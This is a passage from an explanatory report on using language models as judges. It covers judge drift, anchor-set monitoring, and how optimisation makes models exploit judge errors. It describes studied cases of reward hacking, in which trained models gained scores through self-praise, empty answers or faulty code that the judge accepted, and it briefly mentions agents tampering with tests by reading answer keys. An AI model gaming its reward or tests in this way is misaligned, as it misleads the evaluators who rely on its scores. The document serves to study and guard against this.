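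Upgrading the judge model can also introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search. Newer versions of a model were not consistently better with the same prompt, and they misjudged some items that the earlier version had judged correctly.

### How an anchor set detects a change in the judge

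Rescoring old answers shows whether a judge has changed between two dates, but a company that monitors a product every day needs to know sooner. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a method that watches the candidate and the judge at the same time:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of answers, the anchor set. Neither the answers nor the labels change afterwards.
2. The judge scores every anchor, and the evaluators record the average gap between its scores and the human labels. The gap need not be zero, as long as it stays the same.
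3. During monitoring, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new answers from the candidate.
4. One monitor raises an alarm if scores for the candidate's new answers fall too far. A second monitor uses only the anchors and raises an alarm if the gap moves in either direction.
5. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the other alarm, the evaluators attribute the change to the judge. Otherwise they attribute it to the candidate.

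The anchors include none of the candidate's new answers, so the candidate cannot affect the second monitor. Only a change in the judge, or chance, can set off that monitor's alarm.

False alarms are a serious problem for a monitor that runs continuously. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so someone who repeats it after every new score will eventually get one. When Li repeated such a test on data in which nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs.

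Li's monitor works like a series of fair bets. In a simplified version, an unchanged judge is equally likely to score the next anchor above or below its usual gap. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each score, it bets 20% of its current total that the score will be low. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so the total stays the same on average if the judge hasn't changed.

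The alarm sounds if the money ever reaches 20 units. In a fair game that starts with 1 unit, the chance of this is at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit therefore applies to the whole period, however often anyone checks. If the judge becomes stricter and 70% of its anchor scores are low, the money typically reaches 20 after about 50 anchors.

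Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a series of chatbot answers. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 answers. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the switch in only four runs. The method never misattributed the switch to a change in the candidate, but this is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart, because the main monitor detects only falls in scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

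Giving the judge a stricter prompt was a harder test because it made the candidate appear to get worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 answers for the anchor alarm, and in 91 when the limit was 50. If the judge and the candidate both change, the method reports only the judge's change, so evaluators still have to check the candidate separately. The monitor may also miss a judge that becomes stricter on only one topic, because it pools all the anchors.

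Anchors can also go out of date, because people may change their view of what a good answer is or a newer judge may have seen the anchors in training. Guo found that when Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the titles of 60 papers that an earlier ICLR had accepted or rejected, it recognised 28 and correctly named the first author of 27. Evaluators should therefore keep anchors private and regularly add new ones, while retaining enough old ones to compare the two sets.

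### Splitting a four-point fall

The hospital's score fell from 80 to 76. Suppose its evaluators have 200 anchors with an average human label of 75. In March the judge gave the anchors an average of 77, two points above the labels. In September it gave them 74, one point below. The judge became three points stricter, which accounts for three points of the fall. The diagnostic tool accounts for the remaining point.

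Both figures are uncertain. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 of the tool's answers on each date and the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. The four-point fall has a margin of error of about 1.3 points at 95% confidence. If the change on individual anchors has a standard deviation of 10 points, the three-point change in the judge has a margin of about 1.4. The tool's own change is therefore an estimated fall of one point with a combined margin of 1.9, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9. The hospital has little evidence that the tool got worse.

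This calculation assumes that the judge became stricter on the tool's answers by the same amount as on the anchors. Zhang and Yang found that this assumption can be wrong. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, the judge it replaced, by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors but by 0.73 on a larger set of proposals.

The evaluators can test the assumption by having the new judge score the answers they kept from March, and the old judge score those from September if it is still available:

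| | March answers | September answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 80 | 79 |
| New judge | 77 | 76 |

In this case, both judges' scores for the tool fell by one point. If the judges had disagreed, the evaluators would have to report both figures and ask experts to label some of the answers. Evaluators can separate the judge's change from the tool's by rescoring stored answers without human labels, but they need labels to tell which judge is more accurate.

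### Keeping the old judge or rescoring everything

The simplest way to avoid judge drift is to keep using the same version of the model, a practice called pinning. Its main weakness is that the provider may withdraw that version. This happened during Sunkavalli's study, when Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable after scoring the Portuguese essays but before scoring the English ones. Evaluators can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model themselves, provided they also keep the software and settings fixed.

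Even a pinned judge may miss more mistakes as the candidate systems improve, and its error rates may differ between old and new systems, as they did in Fiedler's biology test.

If the provider withdraws the judge, a similar model from another company may not be an adequate replacement. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges from three providers rank nine chatbots, then compared each ranking with one based on human votes. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the five judges.

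The alternative is to upgrade the judge and rescore every earlier system, which is usually affordable. Rescoring 10,000 answers from each of ten past releases, at 2,000 tokens per answer, would cost between $30 and $1,000 for input tokens at the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list. The greater difficulty is that developers may not have kept the old answers, or may have had to delete them because they contained patient data.

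Before upgrading, evaluators can run a test that Zhang and Yang propose, which takes about 200 judge calls on anchors. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge still distinguish good answers from bad ones? If it gives most answers the same score, do not use it.
2. Does it rank answers differently, by more than the noise between runs of one version? If so, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
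3. Is it only stricter or more lenient overall? If so, adjust its scores using the anchors.

Zhang and Yang chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the test needs more independent trials. Passing the test also leaves considerable error. The test recommended adjustment for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the larger set, the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off before adjustment, and still put 19% on opposite sides after it.

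Some evaluators may prefer to let each version pass its own top 30%. When Guo tested this with the two Opus versions, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. This method may suit a conference with a fixed number of places, but it cannot show progress, because 30% of papers will pass every year regardless of their quality.

For most claims about progress, the best approach is to use a fixed version of the judge between upgrades and to run the old and new versions on the same answers at each upgrade. Evaluators can then rescore the earlier systems with the new judge and keep the old scores for comparison.

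### What a claim of progress should publish

A developer that says its new system is better than last year's should publish:

- scores for both systems' answers to the same questions, from the same judge version, prompt and rubric, preferably in the same week
- the judge's exact version, settings and provider, with the date of every change
- the judge's average gap from the human labels on the anchors at each date, with the number of anchors and a margin of error
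- the share of wrong anchors that the judge passed at each date, because a stable average can hide a rise in false passes
- any change to the rubric, with scores under both the old and the new wording
- the number of judge outputs that the software could not read, and what it did with them.

The last item matters because software can turn an unreadable output into a verdict. Yang and colleagues found that when their program for debates between judges could not read a first-round output, it recorded a vote for answer A. They had not kept the original outputs, so they could not tell how many of the votes were real.

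The developer should also keep the answers so that an independent evaluator can score them again. If last year's answers no longer exist but the old system still runs, the developer can use it to generate new ones. If neither is available, the developer can adjust the old score using the anchors, but should say that the comparison assumes the judge changed by the same amount on both sets of answers.

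## What happens when systems are optimised against the judge

Suppose experts test a judge on 1,000 wrong answers and it passes only ten, all of which cite a study that does not exist. Its false-positive rate is 1%, which most evaluators would accept. A developer then uses the judge's verdicts to train a new model. Whenever the model invents a study, the judge rewards the answer, so training makes such answers more common. If half of the model's wrong answers eventually cite an invented study and the judge passes all of those, the judge's false-positive rate rises to 50%, even though the judge itself has not changed.

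Correcting the score with the judge's old error rates would hardly help. If the new model is right on 60% of questions, and the judge passes all its correct answers and half its wrong ones, the published score would be 80%. Correcting it with the old specificity of 99% would lower it only to 79.8%.

Optimisation here means any process that favours what the judge scores highly, either by training a model towards higher scores or by producing many answers, prompts or models and keeping those that score highest. Neither method requires anyone to intend to mislead the judge.

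### Which part of the score grows

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the judge's systematic error, such as scoring longer or self-praising answers too highly, and noise is its random error. Early in training, true quality usually rises because better answers tend to score higher. Once real improvements become hard to find, adding self-praise may be an easier way to raise the score. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the stage when the bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls.

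Picking the highest-scoring candidate can also inflate its score through noise. Suppose a developer tests 16 equally good prompts, each with a true score of 70, and the noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 75.3 on average. Scoring the winner again on new questions would bring it back to about 70, but would not remove the effect of a bias in the judge, because the judge would reward the same feature again.

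Researchers normally can't observe the three terms separately, so Wang and colleagues planted a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer as usual, and a second added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the combined score. In six of eight combinations of feature and task, the combined score kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A planted bonus is cruder than a real judge's bias, but it shows that the later gains in those six combinations came from the bias term.

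Researchers knew this pattern before model judges became common. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward models, which developers train to predict what people prefer. True reward rose, peaked and then declined as optimisation continued, according to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines hacking, for methods that choose among finished answers, as the existence of a threshold beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward while the measured reward keeps rising.

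### Selection without training

A leaderboard is a simple form of selection. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the model with the highest score has probably been lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its ability. In one case the paper's method estimated that a score was 0.9 percentage points too high and reduced it to 78.3%. Even a correction that small could change the order of two models half a point apart.

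The effect is much larger when developers tune a prompt on a few examples. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions the process had never used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A program marked the answers against known labels, so judge bias did not cause the gap. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 11 points with 16 questions and 3 with 256, so a version is much more likely to get a high score by luck on the smaller test.

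Two prompt-tuning tools, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated their gains by as much as 26 and 7 points respectively when given 16 questions. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the inflation on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Prompt tuning can also exploit faults in the software around a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. One version replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser adopted the placeholder.

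In best-of-many sampling, a system writes several answers to a question and a judge chooses which one to use. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a mistake but gets full marks from the judge. If the system writes 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains such a mistake, and the judge may well choose that answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common result with reward models, in which the quality of the chosen answer first rises with the number of answers and then falls.

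A judge may also be too weak at picking the best answer to help much. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider adequate. But choosing the answer it scored highest gained only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Most of the correlation came from recognising which prompts drew poor answers from every system. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of the comparisons were ties. When the judge compared two answers directly, it gained 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same pairs separately. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised both figures.

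In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a programming task in each of 12 rounds, with each new round starting from the best two solutions of the previous one. Half of each score came from tests and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. On one task, 90 of the 96 solutions in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a hidden set of tests. The code was supposed to merge time intervals that touch, but it also merged some that did not. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks.

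The fault was already common in the first round, and the search kept it because the judge counted it as a correct feature. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, gave high scores to only four faulty solutions out of 96. When Gozel had the judges solve the task themselves, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one. The study covers four small tasks, two of which showed no problem, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

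A judge can still rank systems correctly after they have been optimised against it. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compares prompts from two tuning methods. The judge that had guided the tuning gave one method an average score of 4.68 and the other 4.50, and judges from other model families ranked the methods in the same order. These judges had reference answers, which leave less room for error. Both sets of prompts were tuned, so the agreement supports the ranking but does not show that either score was accurate.

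### Measuring exploitation during training

Training gives a model many more chances to find a judge's errors. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published the most detailed measurements of this in May 2026, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to answer open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A training judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

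The team ran the training twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training. The panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, though the panel is still an imperfect standard.

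To measure hacking, the team looked at what the model had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 78 of those credits, the rate is 39%. This is a cautious estimate because it leaves out credits that only one or two members reject.

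| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credits the weak judge gave, even though the judge's 83% agreement on medical answers might look acceptable for an inexpensive judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The team repeated the medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, and the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points in each.

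Part of that rise may occur because the model is running out of real improvements. It then earns fewer deserved new credits, so mistaken ones make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. But scores on HealthBench, which was not part of the training, also suggest that the weak judge did harm. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

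The team sorted all 53,447 mistaken credits into three types, using GPT-5.4 to describe each failure. The table gives an invented example of each type.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the answer gives only the drug |
| The judge credits something the answer does not state | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about pregnancy, and the answer only advises seeing a doctor |
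| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular cause of anaemia, and the answer discusses anaemia in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Rubric writers could prevent many mistakes of the first type by splitting a criterion into separate parts, such as one for the drug and one for the dose.

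### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

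The panel also rated both models on a seven-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. A model trained on such a rubric can gain by adding more material, even if some of it is false. The trained model's answers did become longer and contain more incorrect claims.

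Using the strong judge instead of the weak one more than halved the fall in overall quality in both fields. But the panel without the rubric still preferred the untrained model, so a better judge does not make up for a bad rubric. The HealthBench result is less reassuring because its rubrics also give about three quarters of their weight to things an answer should include.

The judges without a rubric could also be wrong. They may be biased against long answers, and a doctor might prefer a complete answer to a short one. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, but doctors would need to check the answers to settle the matter. The team also ran each training setup only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

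### Predicting which error a model will exploit

Developers could save a training run if they knew in advance which of a judge's errors the model would find. In November 2026 Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a measure they call exposure. A model can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it and the judge accepts that answer. For one training step, therefore:

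exposure = number of responses × share that contain the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

The table applies this to three invented patterns, with 256 responses per step as in the study.

| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 2% | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

B has the highest exposure and would earn more than twice as many rewards per step as C. A developer who tested only the judge would worry most about C, because the judge accepts it most often. In the study's main runs, the lowest exposure of any pattern that the model went on to exploit was 1.92, and of the three patterns here, only B is above that figure.

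Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on mathematics problems using seven judges. They tested 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer that some judges had accepted in earlier research. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in all 12, while the kind with the highest false-positive rate was first in only six.

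The model exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often. That judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the other, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the meaningless patterns on more than 60% of problems. Its accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal this weakness because those answers almost never contain the patterns.

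Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. On an easy problem, most of the eight are correct, so a meaningless answer that the judge accepts is reinforced only a little. On a hard problem, that answer may be the only one rewarded, and its effect on the model is about 2.6 times as large. Developers should therefore be especially careful with tasks their model can rarely do, which may be the ones where they most want it to improve.

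The experiment made exploitation much more likely than usual. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of the patterns, so the team first trained the model on examples of them. These made up about a quarter of the training examples in the main runs. Six later runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which one the model would exploit first. In the three runs without planted examples, the model did not exploit the judge. Larger models might discover such patterns unaided, or find others that nobody thought to test.

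An exposure below 1.92 does not guarantee safety. In three of the later runs, a pattern that had started at 0.89 to 1.46 took over after the model had begun to exploit another pattern. The 1.92 figure also depends on this model and training method, so other developers would have to find their own.

### Stronger judges

The Scale AI results are good evidence that a stronger training judge reduces exploitation. But a judge can be stronger in general and still be no better at the task, as happened with Opus on the interval problem. Gozel's test checks for this by having the judge attempt the task itself and marking its answers with tests it has not seen. The check cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

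A related method has the judge write its own answer before it sees the candidate's, then accept only answers that match. According to Gozel, an earlier study by Zhou found that this reduced the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. None of the 24 relevant judge setups that Gozel examined in popular evaluation software worked this way.

When Gozel applied the method to the interval task, no faulty solution scored highly in either run. On another task, which neither judge could solve, the number of faulty solutions with high scores rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The search was rewarding solutions that repeated the judge's mistake. The method suits tasks that have a definite answer and that the judge can do reliably, which excludes most advice and writing.

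### Changing the rubric during training

Rubric dropout randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step. Without it, a model can learn to add a tidy summary to every answer because that always satisfies "well organised". If that criterion is missing a third or half of the time, the summary is rewarded less reliably. Each step uses the same criteria for all answers to a question, so the comparison between them stays fair. Evaluators still test the model with the full rubric.

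Yang, Guo and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table shows Sonnet's scores with no dropout and with about half of the criteria left out.

| Field | Dropout | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
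| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with more than 21 without dropout. Stopping training at the right time would have helped more, because the science model without dropout reached 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. The training judge's scores kept rising, so they could not be used to decide when to stop.

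A stronger judge can show when quality starts to fall, as Sonnet did here. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the signal measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it could not have revealed that the rubric rewarded long and inaccurate answers.

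### Tests that no honest answer can pass

Some questions have no supportable answer, and an honest system should say so. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, used such questions to test rubrics written by language models. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the supplied documents contained no trials of prevention. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials proved that the drug did not work. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the lack of evidence scored 36.

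The team tested rubrics from 11 models on 150 tasks. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 of the harder tasks, rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited, so better rubrics are possible. Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat, but the three models given this instruction still had rates between 22% and 49% on the harder tasks.

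These rates depend heavily on which model decides that an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the exploitation rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 made that decision, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6. Both other models also flagged every answer that Opus flagged, so Opus may have been too lenient or the others too strict. The test is more useful for finding bad rubrics than for estimating how common they are, unless people check the verdicts.

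Wahi uses the same idea to catch agents that tamper with a test, for example by reading a stored answer key. Some test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

### Audits before training

Developers can look for a judge's errors before they start training. An exposure audit, which measures how often the model produces each pattern, takes little compute compared with a failed run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for theirs, about 5% of the number in one training run.

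Fixing only the worst error may achieve little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that the model had exploited, the model switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before. An audit should therefore be used to choose a judge that rejects the whole class of empty answers, if one is available. Among newer judges, Qwen3.6-35B accepted one meaningless pattern on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

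Rubrics also need auditing. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion and another revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in a single attempt and 74% for the best rival method. Models trained with the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the model writing the bad answers has a limited number of attempts, and it may miss errors that a model being trained would find over a long run.

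### A final judge kept out of training

None of these methods removes the problem, so developers need a different judge from the one used in training to produce the figure they publish. They can afford a better model for this than for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, which is a serious expense over millions of training answers but modest for a final test.

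The developer must also not use this judge to tune prompts or choose between versions. If the judge scores 16 versions of a model and the developer releases the one with the highest score, luck will inflate that score, just as it did with the 16 prompts. The developer can avoid this by using one judge and one set of questions to choose a version, then a different judge and unused questions to produce the published score.

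A new judge may still share the training judge's errors, as members of a panel often share each other's. It also needs different criteria from those used in training. Scale AI's panel, which played no part in training, preferred one medical model when it used the training rubric but rated that model worse when it judged without the rubric. The developer should have people write a new rubric that gives real weight to false and irrelevant statements, or have the judge compare whole answers without a rubric.

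Experts also need to label answers the system wrote after the optimisation, because the judge's earlier error rates may no longer apply. Suppose they collect 100 wrong answers from before the optimisation and 100 from after it. If the final judge passes 5 of the earlier answers and 30 of the later ones, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The developer should then recalculate the published score with the new error rates, or replace it with the result of experts grading a random sample of the system's answers.

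## What official guidance asks, and two claims worked through

Public bodies have begun to advise evaluators on using language models as judges. Most of this advice is voluntary, and evaluators can follow it and still collect very little evidence about a judge's errors.

### The international guidance

The advice with the widest backing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which completed its best-practice document in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the document as the Network's first in its post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is meant for third-party evaluators, who test AI systems for governments and businesses.

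The Network accepts a model judge with a detailed rubric when a program cannot check the answers. It says evaluators should first consider whether a rule-based grader would be enough, and whether automatic grading would distort what they want to measure. The table shows how strongly the Network words its main requests.

| Request | Wording |
|---|---|
| Validate the judge against people on a representative sample | "Should" |
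| Use the same rubric and judge for every system compared | "Should" |
| Check the judge for bias and calibration | "Should" |
| Keep logs of the judge's work, with the model version, provider and settings | "Should" |
| Use several judges or rubrics and measure their agreement | "May also consider" |
| Use prediction-powered inference | "May also consider" |
| Collect a minimum number of human labels | No request |
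| Keep the false-positive rate below a set limit | No request |

The first request sets no minimum sample size, so a very small sample could satisfy it. Suppose people label 20 answers and agree with the judge on 19. The agreement rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. If one answer in ten is wrong, the sample will contain about two wrong answers. A judge that passes half of wrong answers would still reject both of them a quarter of the time.

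The request for logs is more demanding, because full logs let an outsider score the same answers with another judge and check whether the original judge's scoring has drifted.

The Network also wants evaluators to tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another. Its rule of thumb is 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. The split guards against prompts that happen to work well only on the tuning items, but it doesn't guard against a judge's bias.

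The guidance does not cover some of the most consequential claims. It excludes tests of a model's safeguards, including automated tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so it does not apply to a claim that a model resists harmful requests. It also excludes AI agents and professional-level expert tasks, so it probably does not apply to a claim that an AI system diagnoses better than doctors.

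### Drafts in the United States and a code in Europe

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31. The Network built on this guide and still linked to the draft in its July document.

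*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists "What are best practices for reliable use and validation of LLM-as-a-judge?" among the open problems in measuring AI. An evaluator who follows current advice is therefore not meeting an established standard like those for weighing scales.

In August 2026 NIST published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method in which an organisation decides what it wants to know, then puts together its own tests and tools. Organisations can apply it "as needed". This flexibility suits the many different uses of AI, but it leaves the choice of check to the organisation, which may be the one making the claim.

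The announcement does not mention the risk that a measure becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it. Civil rights groups had raised this risk with NIST in March, in a letter signed by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They warned that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation, so a framework that omits discrimination could lead developers to neglect it.

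NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November, is about a different question, how to measure uplift, which is the difference an AI system makes to what people can do. NIST invites comments on it until February 22.

The European Union comes closest to a requirement. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security, and according to the Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter lists three things that an evaluation must show. Each has a consequence for model judges:

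- Internal validity means that the result reflects what happened in the test and not a fault in the method. A judge that passes many wrong answers is such a fault.
- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. A judge's accuracy on short practice questions may not carry over to real conversations.
- Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result, which is hard if the judge's provider has changed or withdrawn the model.

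Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The three requirements apply to an evaluation as a whole, so an evaluator still has to decide how much human labelling is enough to show that a judge's errors have not distorted the result.

### Whether the check gets stricter as the stakes rise

The guidance supports requiring stronger evidence for a claim about cancer diagnosis than for one about a chatbot's tone, but only in general terms. The Network suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk and average accuracy for typical performance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a similar suggestion from NIST's draft, that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The word "may" makes this optional, and the 'behavior' is that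 of the candidate system, so a developer could report the worst case faithfully and still rely on a judge that misses most of the bad answers.

Two other pieces of advice link the evidence to its use. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the Network's members agreed on before writing their guidance. One is that evaluators should explain their justifications and uncertainties when they use results to support claims about the real world. In AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision their work will inform, asking who will make it and which results would change it. This is a sensible way to decide how much to check a claim, but it does not specify which check to use.

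The EU's Code ties its demands to risk by applying its Safety and Security chapter only to the most advanced general-purpose models. But whether the chapter applies depends on the type of model, regardless of what is claimed about it. A small specialised model that reads X-rays would fall outside the chapter, even though a false claim about it could harm patients.

In its comments on NIST's draft, NFHA went further and asked for a tiered framework, with stricter standards for AI used in areas such as housing, lending, healthcare and criminal justice. Evaluators in these areas would add human review, attempts to make the system fail, and tests in real use. NFHA had seen the value of human review in its own evaluation of models that recommended houses to buyers, where people examining the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that automatic scoring had missed. That evaluation also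 depended on a judge model that its provider might withdraw, so NFHA asked that evaluators plan for a replacement.

The researchers at Princeton University would base the standard on whether a person checks the system's work. They suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy might be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. They point to aviation, where an aircraft system must meet a reliability target that depends on the consequences of failure. No similar targets exist for model judges. A regulator could create them by setting a maximum false-positive rate for each class of claim and the level of confidence with which a developer must show that a judge stays below it.

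### A claim that a model resists harmful requests

Developers often support a safety claim with an attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit a harmful answer that succeed. An automated judge usually decides which answers are harmful. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the reported rate will be half the true rate, and the model will look safer than it is.

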